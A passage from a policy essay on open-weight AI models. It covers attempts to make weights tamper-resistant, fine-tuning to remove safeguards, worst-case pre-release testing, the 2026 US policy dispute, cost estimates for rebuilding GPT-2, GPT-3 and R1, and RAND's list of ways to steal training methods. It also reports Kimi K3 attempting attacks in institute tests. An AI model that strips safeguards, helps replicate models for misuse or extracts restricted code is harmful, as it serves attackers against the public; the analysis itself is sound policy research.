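Other researchers try to make the weights hard to modify. In one method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal calculations in the way that best brings out an unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite the disturbance. After many rounds, an adversary should find it harder to restore the unwanted behaviour.

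So far the gains have been small. The best methods that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed resisted fine-tuning on only dozens or hundreds of examples. The researchers chose not to test TAR, a well-known method, because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at other tasks.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

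The most promising recent result comes from combining filtering with resistance training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, adjusted the weights in the opposite direction from normal training to make the models worse at predicting medical text. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model to match one trained on unfiltered text then took more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

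If the factor of twenty carried over to the EleutherAI attack, which is far from certain, the computing cost would rise from $170 to $3,400, an amount a criminal gang could easily pay. Twenty times as much text on a specialised and secretive subject might be much harder to find, although an adversary could partly compensate by training repeatedly on the same documents.

These methods also have to be applied during training, so they cannot protect models already in circulation, and they help only if the publisher is willing to use them. Kimi K3, for example, attempted attacks in the British and American institutes' tests without anyone having to remove its safeguards.

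### Testing the worst version before release

A publisher that cannot prevent tampering can still test what tampering would produce. Ordinary safety tests examine the model as its developer built it, with its refusals intact. Casper and colleagues argue that tests of an open-weight model must also cover versions deliberately altered for harm, because adversaries will use those.

OpenAI carried out the best-known test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer intrusion. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and on hacking competitions. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in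 both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 concerns the absolute danger of the model, while the comparison with other open-weight models concerns what its release adds:

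*added risk = harm an adversary could do with the new model − harm it could do with models already public*

This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an adversary can download an equivalent, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Each publisher can go slightly beyond the last and truthfully report a small increase, yet after ten such releases the total may be large. It also gives no reassurance about a model clearly ahead of all other open-weight models, where the decision matters most.

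The test has practical limits too. A small publisher may lack the skilled staff and plentiful computing power that OpenAI had. OpenAI also judged its own product. The result reflects what people knew how to do with the model in August 2025. Somebody may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to better tools, and OpenAI can no longer withdraw it.

### Licences and time to prepare

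Publishers usually attach a licence to their weights, and many licences forbid harmful uses. These terms can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose in court, but they do little to deter a ransomware gang or an intelligence service, and the publisher would rarely learn of a breach. The newer terms on Chinese models have a more commercial purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that they now require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

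A delay before release can help more if defenders use the time to repair the flaws that the best closed models find. In May 2026 Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of how Mythos finds such flaws. The committee took this as a sign that federal defenders urgently needed access to such models.

Defenders may not have long to prepare. According to the committee's later report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cyber skills. Barry estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind, but across a broader range of cyber skills. A bank that takes a year to replace old software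 would be too late on either figure.

The committee also points to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is hard to tell how much the model contributed, since skilled criminals also break into banks without one. But the case suggests that defenders have to prepare for models that are already public as well as for the next release.

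### The dispute of July 2026

The United States first seriously considered restricting open weights in 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify them and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act if they grew. At the time, open-weight models could not yet carry out a simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end.

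Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument over open-weight models. On 22 July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the company may have distilled American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions. Shepard and Eastland reported in Business Standard that many in the industry took these statements as a sign that a ban on open-weight models might follow.

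On 24 July dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the government not to curb open models. OpenAI also signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" and argued that open systems make advanced AI more widely available and easier to adapt. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards.

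Anthropic did not sign the letter. Critics including David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all models, open and closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. He had refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's claim about safeguards. He argued that open-weight models carry a greater risk of cyber and biological attacks because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use.

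The disagreement about safeguards is partly about two different activities, studying safeguards and keeping them in place. Open weights clearly help people study them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could examine how filtering works, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. The evidence favours Amodei on keeping safeguards in place, because every protection that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed against at least one attack that requires the weights.

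Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that run open-weight models, whoever publishes them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because most of its business is also in closed models, though it has published open-weight ones.

Mandatory testing would restrict the release of models that fail only if failing can block a release. If failing has no consequences, the test will change little. Open-weight models would probably fail more often, because a fair test would have to account for tampering, whereas the developer of a closed model could count its filters and its power to close accounts as safeguards. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models in the same month.

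### Whom a restriction would bind

An American law could stop OpenAI, Meta or Nvidia from publishing a model, but not the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish stronger open-weight models. An adversary that lost access to the next American release would download a Chinese one instead. The United States could forbid its citizens to use Chinese models, but foreign intelligence services and criminals abroad would still have them.

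Sanctions might put some pressure on the publishers. In July the Chinese authorities warned that they would retaliate against American penalties on Chinese AI companies. China itself could delay public release far more effectively, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would delay criminals and most governments, but not the Chinese state, which could still turn to the companies under its jurisdiction.

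A restriction in one country would also harm that country's own researchers and companies. Its researchers would lose models that they can take apart, and would have to study foreign ones or ask closed developers for access. Its companies would lose a cheap alternative. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. He cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out companies that run the models on their own machines, so they may understate the total use of open-weight models.

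Companies choose open-weight models for their flexibility as well as their price. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while it could adapt an open-weight model however it liked. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish American open-weight models, but Uren considers them weaker than the Chinese ones. If American law restricted these releases, users would have an even stronger reason to choose a Chinese model, and adversaries would be little affected.

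### The House report of November 2026

The joint report on Chinese open-weight models appeared on 20 November 2026. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, had spent seven months investigating why American companies use the models. Their investigators questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove, because people can copy, modify and rename it, and build it into other products.

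Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairmen also propose a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Other recommendations concern sharing threat intelligence, reporting cyber incidents involving AI, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

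Most of these measures protect Americans from Chinese models they might install themselves, but would have little effect on an adversary that downloads the same models to attack Americans. The exceptions are the proposals on intelligence and incident reports, which could help defenders learn faster how attackers use a new model.

There is also little evidence that installing the models has caused harm. Yeni Şafak notes that the chairmen did not show that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Uren finds their account of the security risks vague, since it rests partly on the claim that ordinary tests may miss problems, which is true of any model. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted and checks it. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington,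 predicts that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The recommendation that Uren likes best would probably also help adversaries. The chairmen want a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to the best closed American models for training, which would let developers distil from them with permission. If this worked, American companies would depend less on China, but the release lag would shrink and anyone could download the models. The government could reduce this risk by supporting only developers who filter their training data and run a worst-case test. It could apply these conditions to developers who want its support, but it could not impose them on Moonshot or Z.ai.

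None of the recommendations has become law. Both chairmen will lose their posts in January 2027, because the Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the new majority to take up AI but say it is unclear how. Support for American open models may survive the change. In September Congress advanced a separate bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Some companies may act before any law passes. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

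## Rebuilding a model from published results

An adversary who cannot wait for a model's public release, or who wants one that nobody will publish, can replicate it. This means training a new model to match the original, using published descriptions and the adversary's own data and computing power. The original developer cannot prevent this by guarding its weights, and may never learn of it. The obstacles are the money, accelerators and skill required.

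Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including people who rebuilt GPT-2. For GPT-3, the main source is Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Many of its figures are informed guesses with wide ranges.

### From the paper to a working model

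A replicator starts with the original developer's paper, which may give the architecture and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights are adjusted at each step. Finding good values by experiment means training many models, so published values save money. When EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, it relied on the values in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had not trained a model of exactly that size, so the team chose a learning rate between those of two GPT-3 versions (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). Rethink Priorities estimates that using OpenAI's values saved EleutherAI about a month.

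The replicator then has to assemble comparable data, because developers often describe their training text only briefly and don't release it. EleutherAI trained its model on the Pile, a collection of more than 825 gigabytes from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Black and colleagues thought the difference in training data was probably the largest known source of uncertainty in comparing the two models.

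The training code has to divide the work among many accelerators and keep them all busy. EleutherAI adapted tools that Nvidia and Microsoft had published, but Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of complete open code still delayed EleutherAI by about two months, and the lack of ready-made data by about another month. For most groups that wanted to replicate a model, though, the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by expertise.

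Some mistakes lower a model's quality without stopping the training program. EleutherAI's code accidentally used two separate copies of a component where the design called for one shared copy, and the team noticed too late to restart. Small experiments suggested that the mistake had done no harm, but a replicator who can afford only one full run can't retrain to fix such errors.

Finally, the replicator compares the new model with the original on the same tests. Rethink Priorities counts a replication as successful if the architecture is identical and the scores differ by no more than 2 per cent. Even the comparison can be expensive when the original is closed. EleutherAI had to test GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and for most of the tests it could not afford to include worked examples in the prompt.

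### Connor Leahy's attempt, June 2019

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2. At the time, the largest version OpenAI had published had 355 million parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on collecting data and testing code. Before the project, he had never worked with this type of network or with Google's AI processors.

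Google supplied the computing power, which was the most expensive part of the project. It had first lent Leahy some processors through a free programme for researchers, but they had too little memory, and he almost gave up. When Google's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned what he was trying to do, and they lent him a much larger machine, which he used for about a week. Leahy told Shevlane that the computing power for the project was worth about $43,000.

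OpenAI had released code for the model's structure, but not the training code or all the settings. Leahy considered the released code about 80 per cent of what he needed. He was unsure how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training, and guessed how it had joined separate documents. OpenAI's method of adjusting the weights needed more memory than he had, so he used one that needed less. He also collected his own set of web pages and made the program favour long texts.

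His model turned out much worse than GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that a model gave to each token that actually came next:

*perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)*

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. Leahy obtained the scores below with OpenAI's help and published them in *Addendum*.

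| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper text (PTB) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy suspected that his model wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2. He had thought it was better because of errors in his testing, such as mixing training text with test text. Rowan Zellers, who led development of a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so a few differences in data and settings were enough to ruin the result.

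Leahy had planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Jack Clark of OpenAI called him and described how propagandists might use it, which made Leahy more worried but did not change his mind. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI. The researcher thought that releasing this model would do little harm, but that the field needed to get used to caution before it built more dangerous ones. This persuaded Leahy not to release the model. By then he knew how weak it was, so the decision was largely symbolic, though he thought somebody might have used the weights as a shortcut to a better model. OpenAI could influence him because he announced his plans and wanted to hear objections, whereas an intelligence service or criminal gang would do neither.

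### OpenGPT-2, August 2019

Two months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, succeeded and published their weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience in language modelling. They started from the published code for Grover, changed it to train a model as GPT-2 was trained, and kept most of the settings. They therefore avoided much of the guesswork that had caused Leahy's attempt to fail.

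For data, the students followed OpenAI's description of its own collection, which came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and liked. They kept links with more than three favourable votes, extracted the text, and discarded anything not in English. They also removed near-duplicates, documents shorter than 128 tokens, and Wikipedia pages, which many tests draw on. OpenAI had not said exactly how it cleaned its text, and its researchers did not answer the students' questions. The students published their collection, so anyone repeating the work could skip this step.

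The result had a similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the test texts. Shevlane describes it as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had published that month.

The students estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They trained ten models with slightly different methods, so the whole project used about $500,000 worth, all of which Google provided for free. The first model turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to spend more than a month on training could have trained one model for less than $10,000. An adversary who followed the students' method could therefore have paid for a single run and avoided most of the cost of the experiments.

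Google had a commercial reason to help. Programmers have to adapt the training code for a large model to a particular kind of processor, and Google was competing with Nvidia to make its processors the standard. Research that used Google's processors would attract paying customers. After Leahy's project attracted attention, Google's staff asked the students to publish quietly. In the same month, Nvidia released code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters on its own processors, but not the model's weights.

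AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, correctly lists OpenGPT-2 as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have rebuilt GPT-2. Such an actor would have had to pay for the machines or deceive a sponsor. The students' release mattered more to adversaries who could do neither, because they could now download the finished model. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's staged release kept a comparable model from malicious actors for about four to seven months, rather than the nine months that OpenAI's schedule took.

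### The successors to GPT-3

Rebuilding GPT-3 was a much larger job, because developers had to split its 175 billion parameters across many accelerators. Leahy had become a leading member of EleutherAI, which set out to publish an equivalent so that researchers without much money could study it. He told Shevlane that he could not have done this alone, but that five to ten good engineers could solve the technical problems.

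| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | How it compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Comparable only to the smaller versions |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Between the 6.7-billion version and the full model |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | About 2 per cent less accurate on average over 14 tests |
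| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | July 2022 | 176 billion | Similar in size and design, but multilingual and not a replica |

EleutherAI never reached its goal of reproducing the full-sized GPT-3. Google again offered free computing, but not nearly enough for a model that large, and by December 2020 the group was ready to abandon it. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy accelerators and let EleutherAI train on them for free. In return, the group would test the hardware and advise the company on what such training required. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the order, but EleutherAI eventually trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100 accelerators.

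Meta had far greater resources and used 992 A100s for OPT. Rethink Priorities counts OPT as the first successful replication of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI's publication, though it only just met the 2 per cent limit. Users complained that OPT was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a success. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers it approved. The company Hugging Face led the BLOOM project, whose model anyone could download, and French state agencies paid for more than $3 million of computing.

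DeepMind, a well-equipped rival owned by Google, moved much faster. By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, it had trained a better model, Gopher. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors, but had not fully appreciated how useful such models were or how reliably they improved with size. For such a developer, the news that GPT-3 worked was more useful than any detail in the paper. Rethink Priorities estimates that, without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make either discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

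The study found no GPT-3-like model from a university, a very small company, an independent group or a state laboratory working alone. Every publicly known one came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, sometimes with academic or state partners. This is good evidence that small groups had not built such a model, because they had obvious reasons to publish. It is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would keep a successful project secret. BLOOM shows that a state can also pay capable outsiders to build a model.

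### What a training run costs

A simple formula gives the approximate computation needed to train such a model:

*training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

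OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives:

*6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP*

Two further assumptions turn this into a price. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, then:

*3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 220,000 accelerator-hours*

*220,000 × $2 = $440,000*

A thousand such accelerators would finish in about nine days. A frontier model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses almost 1,600 times as much compute. Under the same assumptions, training it would take about 350 million accelerator-hours and cost about $700 million. Even with 100,000 accelerators, it would take almost five months.

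Reaching the assumed speed requires modern hardware and a competent team. According to *OPT* (2022), Meta reached at most 1.47 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each of its A100s, and at that speed the GPT-3 run would cost about $1.2 million. Newer accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain the assumed speed.

Prices vary just as much. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes retraining the smallest GPT-2 with the programmer Andrej Karpathy's software on a server with eight A100s, which comes to $1.67 per accelerator-hour. O'Brien and colleagues assumed $5 in their experiments on filtered training data. At that price, GPT-3 would cost $1.1 million and the frontier model more than $1.7 billion.

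A replicator also does not need to copy the original model's size. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its finding implies that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with about a third of the computation. With the original assumptions of $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the formula gives a training cost of about $150,000. The smaller model would also be much cheaper to run.

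### What the sum omits

These figures cover only one successful run. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing power for GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final run and $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts. For OPT, it estimates $1.7 million and $6 million. If the same ratios held today, computing for the whole project behind the $440,000 run would cost $1.5 million to $1.8 million.

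Staff and data are additional costs. The study estimates the average labour cost of a GPT-3-like project at $1.7 million and the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw training text at $660,000. Each is more than the final run would cost today, although a replicator can now download large collections of prepared text for free. The sum also leaves out fine-tuning and, for recent models, the training to reason through problems and use tools.

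Hardware failures raise the cost of training because the accelerators work in step, so one breakdown can stop them all. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Smaller runs have fewer failures. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two accelerator failures a week.

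Operators limit the damage from failures by saving the weights regularly and returning to the latest copy. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of a 65-billion-parameter open model saved 360 copies and kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use. People still have to diagnose the problems. Meta's team restarted OPT's training by hand at least 35 times in two months and removed more than 100 faulty servers. Training also became unstable at times, and the model's predictions suddenly got worse. Limiting the size of each adjustment to the weights helped. Meta published a log of these problems, from which later replicators can learn some of the practical knowledge that papers usually omit.

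A replicator can partly make up for inexperience with money. Rethink Priorities estimated that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 on a computing budget of $2 million required the talent and hardware of one of the three to seven leading AI laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough, because they could pay for more failed attempts and for rented machines. RAND's limit for a whole state-backed (OC4) operation is also $10 million, while its limit for a crime syndicate (OC3) is $1 million. At today's prices a syndicate might come close to replicating GPT-3, but it could download a better model for free.

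### Cheaper copies and a more expensive frontier

The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-3 has fallen quickly. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million in 2020 and $1.7 million for Meta two years later, compared with $440,000 or less in the calculations above. Better processors, software and training methods each explain part of the drop. Rethink Priorities notes that the A100s Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as the chips used for GPT-3.

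Researchers disagree about how quickly those methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the requirement would fall about 4,000-fold with a halving time of five months, 180-fold with eight months and 20-fold with 14 months.

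Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) questioned whether any single rate applies in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations in small models and added estimates for others from the literature, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and its successors. If they are right, a large developer benefits much more from new methods than a group training a small model, and a forecast based on frontier laboratories would overstate what small replicators can do.

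Meanwhile, developers have spent the savings, and much more, on larger models. The estimates RAND cites for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are many times the cost of GPT-3's final run, and the $700 million run above would cost almost 60 times as much as GPT-3's did. An actor with a fixed budget can therefore train a better model each year and still fall further behind the frontier. The falling cost of a given level of ability matters more to an actor that needs only that level. A state that wants to match the best current model has to meet the rising cost of frontier training and also obtain the accelerators.

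### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, are a more recent test of how quickly others can rebuild a published method. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1-preview, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its method. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics, let it try each one many times, and adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the full training code.

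Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to supply the missing parts. In another project, TinyZero, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the method to train a three-billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its own attempts for less than $30 of computing. This reproduced the basic effect, but only on one narrow task.

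*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test. DeepSeek had reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition after being trained with DeepSeek's method. A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the published method on a model from the same family, which scored only 30 per cent. They found several problems, including that the model's answers became too uniform during training. After they corrected these, the model reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The team published its code and data in March 2025, about two months after R1's release.

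The gap between 30 and 47 resembles Leahy's experience with GPT-2, since in both cases following the paper faithfully produced a much weaker model. This time an experienced team found the missing details within weeks and published them. It also started from weights that Alibaba had already paid to train. Neither project rebuilt the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The quick reproductions show how fast a reasoning method can spread among groups that already have a good model to apply it to. A group without one would still have to download one or pay for the long initial training that makes up most of the sums above.

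## Limiting the know-how and computing power that rebuilding needs

To rebuild a developer's model, others need training text, skilled people, methods and computing power. The developer can do little to withhold the first two. Much of the text is on the public web, and anyone can download large prepared collections for free. Skilled people live in many countries. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times report. However, developers can keep their methods secret, and governments can restrict exports of the accelerators that provide computing power.

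### Publishing less

AI researchers traditionally share their methods freely. Shevlane describes how they present their work in conference papers and upload the code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the results and build on them. Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, and the authors can ask only for a citation. Careers depend on this custom, because employers judge applicants by their publications and sometimes consider publications when deciding promotions.

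OpenAI gradually published less about how it built its models. It withheld GPT-2's training code and data, but its GPT-3 paper still gave the settings that EleutherAI reused. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but left out the model's size, architecture, training data, training method and the amount of computing power used, citing competition and safety. Most closed models now come with reports of this kind.

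Keeping methods secret probably delays others by a matter of months. Rethink Priorities' estimates for the GPT-3 paper suggest this, and a strong rival may need only the news that something works, as DeepMind did. Customers can also notice some advances just by using a product, and RAND gives reasoning models as an example. DeepSeek published its own method for training them four months after o1-preview appeared. Secrecy therefore delays others only until another developer finds and publishes the method.

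Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims about its training or repeating its experiments. It also hinders safety research. For example, because developers do not disclose what they filter out of their training data, it is hard to explain why filtering worked for EleutherAI and apparently not for OpenAI.

Publishing safety methods while keeping the rest secret is hard because many methods make models both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017. RAND notes that an adversary who had obtained it earlier could have made every later model much more usable and better behaved. Withholding it would have denied the same improvement to everyone working on safety. RAND takes no position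 on which methods developers should share and calls the question highly contested.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* on 20 July 2026 to help developers protect whatever they decide to keep secret. It covers methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it cheaply. A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers and ban them from laptops, but it cannot confine a method this way because engineers have to discuss it, write it into code and present it to their managers.

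The most valuable methods can be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code is somewhat protected by its length, because nobody can memorise it.

RAND lists 44 unauthorized ways to obtain the methods needed to rebuild a model. Most come from its earlier study of model weights. The six new ones mostly involve watching, listening or getting people to talk.

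| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that lacks the latest security fixes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Obtaining the secret material a login system relies on |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of a document |
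| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code from an internal coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 9 | Tapping communications |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over somebody's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Going through a supplier that holds the information |

The twenty experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human sources, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. Because these are judgements rather than counts of attacks, they are better evidence of where developers are vulnerable than of how often attacks succeed.

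The value of a stolen method also depends on the thief. Unlike stolen weights, a method can improve every model the thief later trains, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to train one. A criminal gang without these could only sell it. An organisation with good engineers but too few accelerators might gain the most, because a method that halves the computation needed helps it as much as doubling its supply of chips. Chinese developers under American export controls are in roughly this position.

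### What the security levels demand

RAND proposes five levels of protection for methods. Each level builds on the ones below it and is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, the developer encrypts every device that holds sensitive research and bans sending that research over insecure channels. Teams share it only with colleagues who need it. Departing employees go through a formal exit procedure, and everyone receives security training. RAND considers these measures cheap for what they achieve.

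At level 3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, the developer divides its research into formal compartments and keeps a list of who may access each. Staff can no longer use their own devices or removable storage for research, and software monitors for unusual behaviour.

Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. Employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in their work. The developer shields rooms against radio signals, plants false information to trace leaks and bans coding assistants that run on outside computers.

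At level 5, the most sensitive work is done only in isolated, shielded buildings with no outside network connection. Nobody works remotely, and staff undergo something like a government security clearance. RAND's list also includes on-site living quarters. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Preparing these measures takes years and may require government help. Even then, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

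The rule against belonging to two compartments would especially hurt research, since good ideas in AI often combine work from several areas. A developer could lose more time to precautions than a thief would have gained. RAND's experts largely agreed that the strictest measures were necessary against states and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs.

### Linwei Ding at Google

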